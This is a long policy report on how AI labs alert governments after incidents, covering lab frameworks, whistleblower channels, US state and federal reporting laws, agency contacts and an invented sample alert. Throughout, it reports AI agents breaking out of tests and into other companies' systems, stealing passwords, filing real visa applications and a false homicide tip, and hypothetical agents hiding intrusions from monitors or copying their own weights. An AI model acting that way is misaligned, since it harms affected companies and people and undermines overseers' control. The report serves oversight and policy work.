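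Meta also has a framework, though outsiders may find it hard to tell when it applies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Meta make its thresholds measurable and set up a way to audit the framework. The table leaves Meta out because the institute's assessment doesn't quote any wording on notification.

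| Lab | Trigger for telling a government | Wording | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Incident that the law makes reportable | "will" report by the deadline | No one named |
| OpenAI, same document | Incident where other outreach seems "advisable" | Will consider it | No one named |
| xAI, June 2026 | Incident that the law makes reportable | "will" provide the incident report | No one named in the incident section |
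| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Model capability that poses an unmitigated public risk | "aim to share" information | No one named |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None in the governance section | None | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, with no stated role in alerts |

None of these passages mentions the police. Where a lab uses the word "will", it promises little more than to obey the law.

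After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must report any security breach immediately and that it would not tolerate late notification. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, citing Axios, reported in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that the statement did not specify any penalties.

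### People who can call without the lab's consent

If the lab doesn't alert the authorities, an affected party that notices the break-in can do so without anyone's permission. Hugging Face alerted them before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

Companies that test models for a lab may be the first to see evidence of an incident. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. Google didn't tell the public for nearly two months, until the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A tester could in principle alert the police itself, but it would have to weigh that against its confidentiality agreement and the risk of losing the customer.

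A cloud provider may see unusual traffic leaving the servers it rents to a lab without knowing that an AI agent is behind it. None of the 2026 incidents described so far was discovered this way. Few providers would report one of their largest customers to the police over a traffic pattern alone.

Outside researchers have already linked OpenAI's agents to several incidents. They work from the traces that agents leave in public, so they may be able to show that something happened but not which lab was responsible. They also have no standing contact at an agency, and a duty officer may not know how to assess their evidence.

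Employees know the most about an incident and risk the most by reporting it, since an engineer who calls the FBI without permission may lose their job. What they do therefore depends partly on whistleblower protection. According to a summary by Anthropic, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects staff who report violations of its requirements, or specific and substantial dangers to public health and safety from catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

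This protection may not cover someone at an outside testing company, because legislators removed contractors from it while amending the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it. An employee who reported an agent's break-in at a small firm could not be sure that SB 53 covered them, though other employment laws might.

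New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened another route by asking workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* predicts that contractors and former employees will use the portal too. The attorney general's office enforces the law and doesn't respond to emergencies, so a complaint there is a poor way to stop an ongoing break-in.

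Employees can also complain inside the company. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its own policy, offers more than one recipient for them, and promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company promptly notifies its board. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded process, which lets staff ask informally about a possible violation. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

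Internal channels like these can get a warning to people who can decide to alert the authorities, but can't force them to do so. Aschenbrenner's memo, for example, reached the OpenAI board.

### Deciding in advance

A lab can avoid some of these delays by agreeing on triggers in advance. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan from researchers at IAPS for incidents involving models already in use. Teams first work out what could go wrong. They then define the events that would signal an incident and write a playbook that gives each person a role and a line of communication. They also rank incidents by impact and urgency.

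Applied to alerts, the playbook might require the security chief to call the FBI within four hours if an agent has entered a computer system outside the lab or someone has copied model weights without permission. The security chief would inform the lawyers and the chief executive but would not need their approval. The decision would no longer wait for people who have reasons to hesitate, and the rule would work even on a Sunday, which is when OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert in July. Afterwards, anyone could check whether the security chief had followed the rule.

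Rules for alerting the authorities work best when the trigger is something staff can see in the logs. Motive, identity and significance take longer to establish, and people can argue about them for weeks. In 2023, a rule telling OpenAI staff to call the FBI whenever a foreign state was behind an intrusion would have changed nothing, because executives believed that no state was involved. A rule that applied whenever outsiders copied confidential technical material would have led to a call.

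Case-by-case judgment has advantages, though. No list covers everything agents might do, and before July 2026 few labs would have thought to write a rule about agents messaging one another. A broad trigger could also send the agencies too many false alarms, while a narrow one lets executives justify not calling by pointing out that the rule didn't require it.

A sensible lab would use fixed triggers for the few events that clearly warrant a call and judgment for the rest, with something like the 5% threshold as a guide. It can also use judgment to decide what the caller discloses and which agencies to contact after the first one. If the lab lets its general counsel stop an alert that a trigger requires, it can ask counsel to send the board a written reason the same day.

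## Reporting duties under United States law

After a security incident, a lab's lawyers have to work out which reports are mandatory and which are voluntary. In the United States, this means checking three state laws on advanced AI, a federal law on critical infrastructure, a securities rule and data-breach laws in all 50 states. Each has its own trigger and deadline, and a serious incident can fall outside all of them.

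Few security failures at an AI lab could be worse than the theft of its best model's weights. Yet if an intruder copied them in February 2027, the lab might have no legal duty to tell any American authority, as long as nobody was hurt, the intruder took no personal data, and the lab's services kept running.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the first of the three state AI laws in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later borrowed much of its wording. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the developer of a "frontier model", one above the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" involving the model to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents.

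- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to bring out this behaviour doesn't count.

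"Catastrophic risk" here means only the danger that a frontier model's actions will lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

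The theft of the weights in the example doesn't qualify. The clause on weights would cover the theft only if it had led to death or bodily injury. The weights may well be worth more than $1 billion, and the law counts intangible property, but the loss has to arise from the model's conduct, and here a human copied a file. A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count as property damage either. The other two clauses cover models that escape control or deceive their developers, and this model did neither.

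The theft would become a critical safety incident if someone later used the stolen model to build a weapon and people died. The lab's 15-day reporting period would presumably start when it learned of the deaths, so the state might first hear about the theft months after it happened.

SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an immediate risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The developer has to work out which authority is appropriate.

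Read literally, the 24-hour duty doesn't require a lab to report that whoever stole its model weights is planning an attack. The duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights isn't one until someone has died or been injured. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, only deception by a model can qualify before any harm has occurred. A court might read the clause more broadly, and a lab would be foolish to stay silent about a credible threat to life.

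The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty. For a company just large enough to face it, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest labs it is a much smaller share.

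Two other duties for large developers could bring an incident to the state's attention. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A lab that reassessed this risk after one of its agents broke out of a test might have to include the result, though perhaps long after the event.

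SB 53 also requires labs to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face the same penalty. If a lab's framework voluntarily promised to tell the FBI about any theft of weights, breaking that promise could violate state law even though the theft itself isn't reportable. This gives lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

A report to California may not reach federal investigators, because the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the federal government but don't have to. Members of the public can submit reports through the same channel, so an affected company or an outside researcher could use it. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Its first annual summary, with anonymised figures, is due on 1 January 2027 and should give some idea of how often labs think the definition applies.

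### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires labs to report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day limit, but legislators negotiated the shorter one, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They also required a report whenever a lab reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

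That office also receives the reports. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Like California, New York requires developers to report imminent risks to life within 24 hours. New York's attorney general enforces the penalties for large developers, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

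The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the deadlines differ. OpenAI identified a link between its agents and the victim on 20 July. If the incident had been reportable and both laws had been in force, New York's deadline would have been 23 July at the latest and California's 4 August. The reasonable-belief test also makes it harder for a lab to delay reporting until it finishes its internal investigation.

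New York probably doesn't require a report of the stolen weights. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final act aligned some key definitions with California's. If the definition of a critical safety incident is one of them, it excludes a theft that injures no one. The earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, had a lower threshold. It covered certain kinds of incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm had happened yet. That test suits stolen weights better, because the theft creates the danger and an early report gives the authorities a chance to act before anyone gets hurt.

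Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Illinois's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

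The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, contains California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. A developer must report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour duty is the same as California's, and the maximum penalties match New York's. The final text could differ, but Davis Wright Tremaine says its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to the other two states'. Under that wording, the stolen weights aren't reportable in Illinois either.

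Two parts of the Illinois bill could still help after an incident. From January 2027, a large developer that operates in the state must file the names and contact details of three people who can answer questions from government agencies. An agency that suspects a lab's agent is behind an attack would at least know whom to call. From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers how the developer applies its safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an outsider would see events that the lab had decided not to report.

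A lab that operates nationwide would probably have to comply with all three laws. It could therefore have to report a single qualifying incident to four state offices, in addition to any report it makes to the police. Each law lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting standard instead. New York would still require a copy of the federal report, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. All three laws let developers amend a report after filing it, so a lab can meet the deadline before it has a complete account of the incident.

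### Critical infrastructure and CIRCIA

The federal law most likely to cover a theft of model weights is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents are covered, and the duties begin only when the agency's final rule takes effect.

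CISA published a proposed rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in April 2024. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 do not establish whether labs must report under CIRCIA. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies ask labs to meet any legal requirements that apply to them, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Each lab therefore has to check whether the final rule is in force and applies to it.

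The law applies to 16 sectors, including energy, finance and information technology, but none is specific to AI labs. Under the 2024 proposal, a company in one of these sectors would generally be covered if it was too big to count as a small business. The leading labs are easily big enough, so any dispute would be about whether they belong to the information technology sector. A lab that also runs a large cloud business, as Google does, would have trouble arguing that it is outside that sector.

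The proposal's definition of a substantial incident includes a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's information systems, and it doesn't require physical injury. Copying a lab's model weights would fit that description well. If CISA has kept this definition and the rule covers the lab, CIRCIA would require the lab to report the theft within 72 hours of discovering it.

If a company misses CIRCIA's reporting deadline, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can take it to court, and the court may hold it in contempt. CIRCIA doesn't set a fixed fine for missing the deadline.

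### Public companies and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that would matter to investors. A company has four business days to disclose an incident after determining that it is material, according to CNA. If the lab in the example discovers the theft on Monday and decides on Wednesday that it is material, the disclosure is due the following Tuesday. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. The SEC can bring an enforcement action against a company that fails to do so.

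This rule applies to labs inside publicly traded companies, such as Google and Meta, but not to private labs. Even a public company could decide that the theft isn't material, especially if most of its income comes from advertising. A company whose main asset is the model would find that much harder to justify. The SEC wants companies to make this judgment without unreasonable delay, but it doesn't set a number of days.

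The filing is public, so the thief can read it. The rule therefore lets the attorney general delay disclosure that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Justice Department's December 2023 guidelines, which Mondaq summarises, give four situations that could justify a delay.

- The intruder used a technique that has no well-known defence, and disclosure would draw attention to the weakness.
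- The affected system holds sensitive US government information that disclosure would expose to further attack.
- The affected system is critical, or part of critical infrastructure, and disclosure would disrupt repairs by revealing that the company knows about the intrusion.
- The government knows of a threat that the company hasn't detected.

The company can send its request to the FBI, which processes it for the Justice Department, either directly or through another federal agency. If the attorney general agrees, the first delay can last up to 30 days. A second can add up to 30 days and a third up to 60, for a total of 120, and a further delay is possible after that. The attorney general can also delay only part of the disclosure, so a company might have to announce the theft but be allowed to withhold the method.

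The lab in the example would get a delay only if the government found that publishing the news would be dangerous, and the theft of something valuable isn't enough by itself. The lab's best argument would be that the thief used an unknown weakness that other labs still had. It could also argue that it was still trying to lock the thief out of a critical system.

The guidelines caution companies against waiting for a materiality decision before they contact the government. A public company has a practical reason to call the FBI early, since four business days leave little time to make a case and get an answer. No other federal or state rule on this list gives a lab the same reason to call the FBI early.

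### State data-breach laws

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers. CNA notes that some states also require a report to regulators, and that separate federal laws cover industries such as healthcare and finance. No comprehensive federal law covers data breaches. Deadlines and penalties vary by state. California and New York both give companies 30 days to notify the people affected, and a company that notifies New York residents must also inform several state offices, including the state police.

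These laws apply to labs as they do to other companies, but model weights aren't normally personal information, so the lab in the example would have nothing to report. However, models can memorise parts of their training data, and someone with the weights might be able to extract people's personal details. A regulator could argue that the theft exposed those details too. This would be a new argument, and a lab would probably resist it.

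An intruder who steals the weights may also copy user accounts, employee records or stored conversations. If these contain the listed kinds of information, the lab would have to notify the people affected. It might then have to tell thousands of customers about stolen account details while having no duty to tell the government about the weights. Many states let police ask a company to delay these notices if sending them would interfere with an investigation, which is another reason to contact investigators early.

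### If the lab's own agent breaks in

Suppose that, in a control incident, one of the lab's agents leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's systems and copies some private code, but again nobody gets hurt. Under the state AI laws, this would not be a reportable loss of control, because that requires death or bodily injury. Stolen code also wouldn't normally cause more than $1 billion in damage. The lab would have to report the incident under these laws only if the agent's behaviour met the test for deception.

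To meet that test, the agent must have used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Breaking into someone else's server isn't enough. An agent that altered its logs to hide the break-in would come closer. One that stole access keys for a monitoring tool would be harder to classify, since it might have tampered with the monitoring without deceiving anyone.

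The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception against the developer. A test of hacking skills usually has another purpose, so a lab couldn't rely on the exception just because the agent was being tested. But the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the lab is the first to judge whether it does. A lab that regards the break-in as an embarrassing accident can easily conclude that it doesn't qualify. This helps explain why Fischer and Presta found that no escape so far had clearly met California's definition.

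Because of the deception clause, SB 53 might well require a lab to report an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server and hid this from the lab's monitors, but it would not require the lab to report a human thief who fooled the same monitors and took the same file. This is odd because the human theft may be more urgent for the police, since there is a suspect to find and possibly a foreign government behind it.

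Most of the other duties fall on the company that the agent broke into. If that company is public, it may have to tell its investors. If the agent exposed personal information, the company may have to notify customers. It may also have to report to CISA if CIRCIA's rule is in force and covers it. These laws place weaker duties on the lab because they mainly concern harm to a company's own systems and data. They could still apply to the lab if the agent also attacked the lab, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

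The company with the duty to report may therefore know less than the lab. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the intrusions. A company can't judge whether an incident is material, or count the customers affected, until it knows the incident happened. If the lab tells the company quickly, the company can start working towards its own reporting deadlines.

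The table assumes that nobody gets hurt in either case.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Intruder copies weights | Lab's agent breaks into another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No report | Lab reports only if the agent met the deception test |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably no report | Probably as in California |
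| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No report | As in California |
| CIRCIA, once its final rule applies | CISA | 72 hours | Report if the rule covers the lab | Victim reports if the rule covers it |
| SEC rule | Investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | Report if the lab is public and the theft is material | Victim reports on the same conditions |
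| State data-breach laws | People affected, and some regulators | Differs by state | No report | Victim reports if the agent exposed personal information |

### The White House statement of 9 October

The Super Intelligence Force seemed to close these gaps on 9 October 2026, when it declared that notifying the government is not optional for AI companies. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model had filed visa applications in May and August. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites Axios' report that the Force called such notification a national security obligation. Taken at face value, that obligation would cover every control incident above, whether or not anyone was injured.

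The statement appears to have no legal force of its own. The Force is not a regulator, and it named no penalty or means of enforcement. To bind private companies, a federal agency needs authority from Congress and normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments first. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, six days after the statement, and did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting. The federal practices published a day later still let labs decide whether to share details of control incidents.

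The government can create a binding duty without a new statute. In 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to order developers of powerful AI models to report on the models' training and on how they protected the weights. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Force's statement is much weaker than such an order, because a company that ignores it hasn't broken an identifiable rule.

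A lab would still have good reason to take the statement seriously. The Force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The FTC can already pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses while misrepresenting how safe its systems are, and the Pentagon can buy from other companies. A lab that wants to keep government contracts might therefore report an incident that no law covers. A lab without such contracts would have less reason to do so.

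On 4 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, said the Force would set out all the laws and regulations for domestic AI labs "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list of existing laws can't create a new duty, but it could be useful if it included the government's reading of the unclear ones, above all whether CIRCIA covers labs. Michael is also in charge of building a system for labs to report incidents, and the Force could recommend making it mandatory. The Force's 120 days, counted from the adoption of its charter, end on 12 February 2027.

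The labs' most recent commitments concern internal safeguards. On 3 December, the Force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement that companies signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they aim to have minimum standards for internal controls and an independent board committee reviewing their compliance.

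None of these commitments requires a lab to tell the government about an incident. An auditor or a board committee might find an incident that management had missed, or press management to report one. But the first people to learn of it would be people the company had hired or appointed. Crowell & Moring notes that the Accord does not support turning its commitments into law right away and says only that this may make sense "over time".

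### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet replaced this patchwork with a federal reporting duty. CNA reported in September that one federal bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Such a law could cover a control incident before anyone was hurt, but it would need a separate provision to cover a person stealing model weights.

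By 4 December, Congress had three broader proposals to consider, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so New York's 72-hour deadline could remain in force alongside a federal one.

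The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan revised it without formal support from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, though the two are still talking. Only the SAFE AI Act has backers from both parties. Even if it became law, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A narrower Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's October report. A standard Pentagon contract clause already requires many defence contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it mainly protects certain defence information and critical support for military operations. It might not cover a lab's commercial model. The Senate bill could require a report on the stolen weights if the lab was a large enough supplier,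 even if no one was injured. It might also cover a break-in by the lab's own agent, depending on how it defines a security incident.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these proposals it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors who still want a federal reporting duty will have to introduce their bills again.

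## What an alert contains and what the agencies do with it

A lab that has decided to alert the US government has to choose whom to contact and what to say. Several agencies take reports of computer incidents, but they have no shared contact point for AI labs. In October 2026 the White House asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a single process, which does not exist yet.

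### Where to call first

A lab can reach the FBI through its local field office or through CyWatch, the bureau's 24-hour cyber operations centre. The field office makes sense if the lab already knows an agent there, but CyWatch is the safer choice at night or on a weekend. CISA takes reports through an online portal.

CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre accept voluntary reports about what AI agents have done, but neither is an emergency service. The NSA set up its centre in 2023 to counter weaknesses in AI systems, work with industry and develop good security practice, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The centre is therefore well suited to receiving technical details, but not urgent calls in the middle of the night.

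The table gives a rule of thumb based on these roles.

| What happened | First call | Next |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copied model weights | FBI | CISA, then the NSA's centre if a foreign state may be involved |
| The lab's agent entered another company's systems | That company and the FBI | CISA, then CAISSI and the NSA's centre |
| The lab's agent sent a false form or an unapproved payment | Whoever received it, and the police if anyone is in danger or money is missing | CAISSI and the NSA's centre |
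| A near-miss | No emergency call | CAISSI and the NSA's centre |

A near-miss belongs in a slower channel because there is no suspect to pursue or victim to help. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as continuous and meant for collective learning, and an incident report as a formal notification to a designated authority. A near-miss fits the description of information sharing. It becomes urgent only if the same weakness might currently be exposing someone else.

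CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require civilian federal agencies to notify and consult CISA about incidents involving their information systems, including systems run by contractors. The visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed might have counted as policy violations, even though nobody breached the State Department's systems. A lab in that position should tell the department directly, because a call to the White House may not reach the department's security staff.

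### What the October practices ask of labs

The last three federal practices of October 2026, numbers 8 to 10, cover reporting. NIST and its co-authors call them "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". Although they come last in the list, the National Law Review notes that they apply throughout an incident.

Practice 8 covers everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only passed through those systems on the way to its target. The lab should give their responders timelines and transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, the practice would cover the owners of the outside accounts that OpenAI's agents used.

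Under Practice 9, the lab first makes every report the law requires, including any it owes to CISA or law enforcement. It then voluntarily shares details of the control incident or near-miss with CAISSI and the NSA's centre. Both want to know what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised.

The visa applications show why the explanation matters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. An ordinary cybersecurity report would have contained little, since no system was compromised, but the explanation would be useful to any other lab that trains agents on copies of live websites.

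For now, the first step will often not apply, because the lab will have no mandatory report to make. CISA sent its final rule on mandatory reporting for critical infrastructure to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review as of 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. Most control incidents so far have also fallen outside the state AI laws. A lab that took the order of the two steps too literally might spend weeks deciding whether it had to report, and tell CAISSI nothing in the meantime. The order is better understood as a warning not to miss a legal deadline because of voluntary sharing, and it gives the lab no reason to delay a phone call.

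In Practice 10, NIST and its co-authors ask labs to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In two earlier practices, they advise labs to prepare by including reporting in their incident drills and setting up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident to the lab. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July to ask the labs whether the agents in its systems were theirs.

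These practices are written for the labs and give affected parties much less help, as an executive of the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*. He advises companies to treat a visit from someone else's agent as an intrusion and report it to CISA, the police, their industry's own channels and any platform the agent abused.

### What the first alert should say

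CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* suggests that a company prepare a description of the incident and the affected organisation's identity and contact details before filling in the form.

- What the lab knows, what it suspects and what it doesn't know, kept apart. A duty officer who can't tell a log entry from a guess may act on the guess.
- Whether the activity is still going on, and what the lab has done to stop it. This decides whether the agency needs to wake anyone up.
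- Which outsiders are at risk, and whether the lab has reached them. An agency may have a contact at a company whose switchboard is closed for the weekend.
- What must stay secret, and why. An unpatched flaw in the victim's server is a good reason, and embarrassment is a weak one.
- A named person whom the agency can reach at any hour and who has the authority to hand over logs.
- What the lab wants the agency to do.

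The alert should also ask affected parties to keep their logs. The Mitiga executive says companies typically delete logs after 90 days, and counts 84 days between the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and OpenAI's notice to the government. On that schedule, investigators would have had six days to save the earliest records of the breach.

Passwords, access keys and model weights don't belong in an alert. A duty officer has no use for them, and every extra copy could leak. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA itself suffered a leak in May 2026, when someone uploaded administrator credentials and other internal data to a contractor's personal account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The lab can say that it holds the transcripts and offer to send them by a secure route.

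Here is how a first alert might look. The companies and the incident are invented.

> **TLP:AMBER.** You may share this with other federal agencies and with the two companies named below.<br>
> At 03:05 UTC on Sunday 7 March 2027, Larkfield AI is reporting that one of its AI agents broke into another company's systems.<br>
> **Known:** Between 23:40 and 02:10 UTC, the agent entered a server belonging to Tarn Payroll and downloaded at least 12 files. Nobody at Larkfield told it to. We stopped it at 02:25 and have kept its logs.<br>
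> **Suspected:** The agent may have found a password for Ostrey Cloud, a supplier to Tarn. We have no sign that it used the password.<br>
> **Unknown:** We don't know whether the files contain personal data, whether other agents did the same, or whether an outsider planted instructions for the agent.<br>
> **At risk:** We rang Tarn at 02:50 and nobody answered. We are calling Ostrey now. Please help us reach Tarn's security staff, and ask them to keep their logs.<br>
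> **Keep secret:** The flaw in Tarn's server is still open. Please don't describe it to anyone outside the response.<br>
> **Contact:** Our duty security lead is on the number below, day and night. Please phone rather than email, because we haven't confirmed that our email is safe. We will call again by 07:00 UTC.

Larkfield sends this alert 40 minutes after stopping the agent, when three large questions are still unanswered. An investigation might answer all three in a week, but by then other intruders could have got into Tarn's server. The third question matters most to the FBI, because planted instructions would mean there is a human suspect to find.

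### What follows the first alert

Later messages fill in the gaps and correct mistakes.

| Stage | What the lab sends |
|---|---|
| Within hours | Whether containment has held, any new victims, and corrections |
| Within days | Reports that the law requires, and technical traces that other companies can search for |
| Within weeks | A full timeline, transcripts for affected parties, and an explanation of what the agent did |
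| After recovery | What the lab changed, how it tested the change, and what risk remains |

Corrections should have their own line because the most important fact can emerge late, as the attacker's identity did in the Hugging Face case. A lab that learns something like this should phone the agencies rather than wait for the next written report.

The explanation takes longest, partly because a lab shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. The agencies advise labs to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that incidents are also hard to reproduce because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions.

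### Sharing labels and safe channels

The label at the top of Larkfield's alert comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of markings that show how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
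- TLP:AMBER also lets the recipient tell its clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN is for the wider security community, but not the public.
- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone. The October practices carry this label.

If an anxious lab marks everything red, a duty officer who follows the label strictly can't share the alert with a colleague, let alone the victim. Larkfield chose amber and named the others who could see the message, which limits publicity without blocking the response. The labels are a convention, not a law, so they don't protect a document from a court order.

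The lab also needs a channel that the intruder can't read. Someone who has stolen an administrator's password may be able to read the company's email and chat, and could use them to follow the response. A lab's own agent can pose the same problem if it obtains stored passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The simplest precaution is to phone from a device that isn't connected to the lab's systems. The lab should look up the agency's number on paper or on that device, since an intruder could have changed the company directory. To send written material, the lab can keep a few accounts with an outside provider, store the passwords off its own network, and exchange encryption keys with the FBI and CISA before an incident. A callback phrase agreed in advance would also keep an intruder from convincing the FBI by phone that the alert was a false alarm.

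### What happens after the call

The FBI decides whether the facts justify opening a case. If it opens one, its agents may visit the lab, ask for logs, interview staff and look for the same traces at other victims. In a theft of model weights, they would look for the thief. If the lab's own AI agent has broken in somewhere, they would also want to know what the lab's staff did and knew.

A report to a local field office about an AI incident may now attract attention higher up. The Justice Department has an AI task force, which includes the FBI and coordinates criminal and civil matters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Under a memorandum of 13 October, the department's components should notify the task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. The task force is also the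 department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

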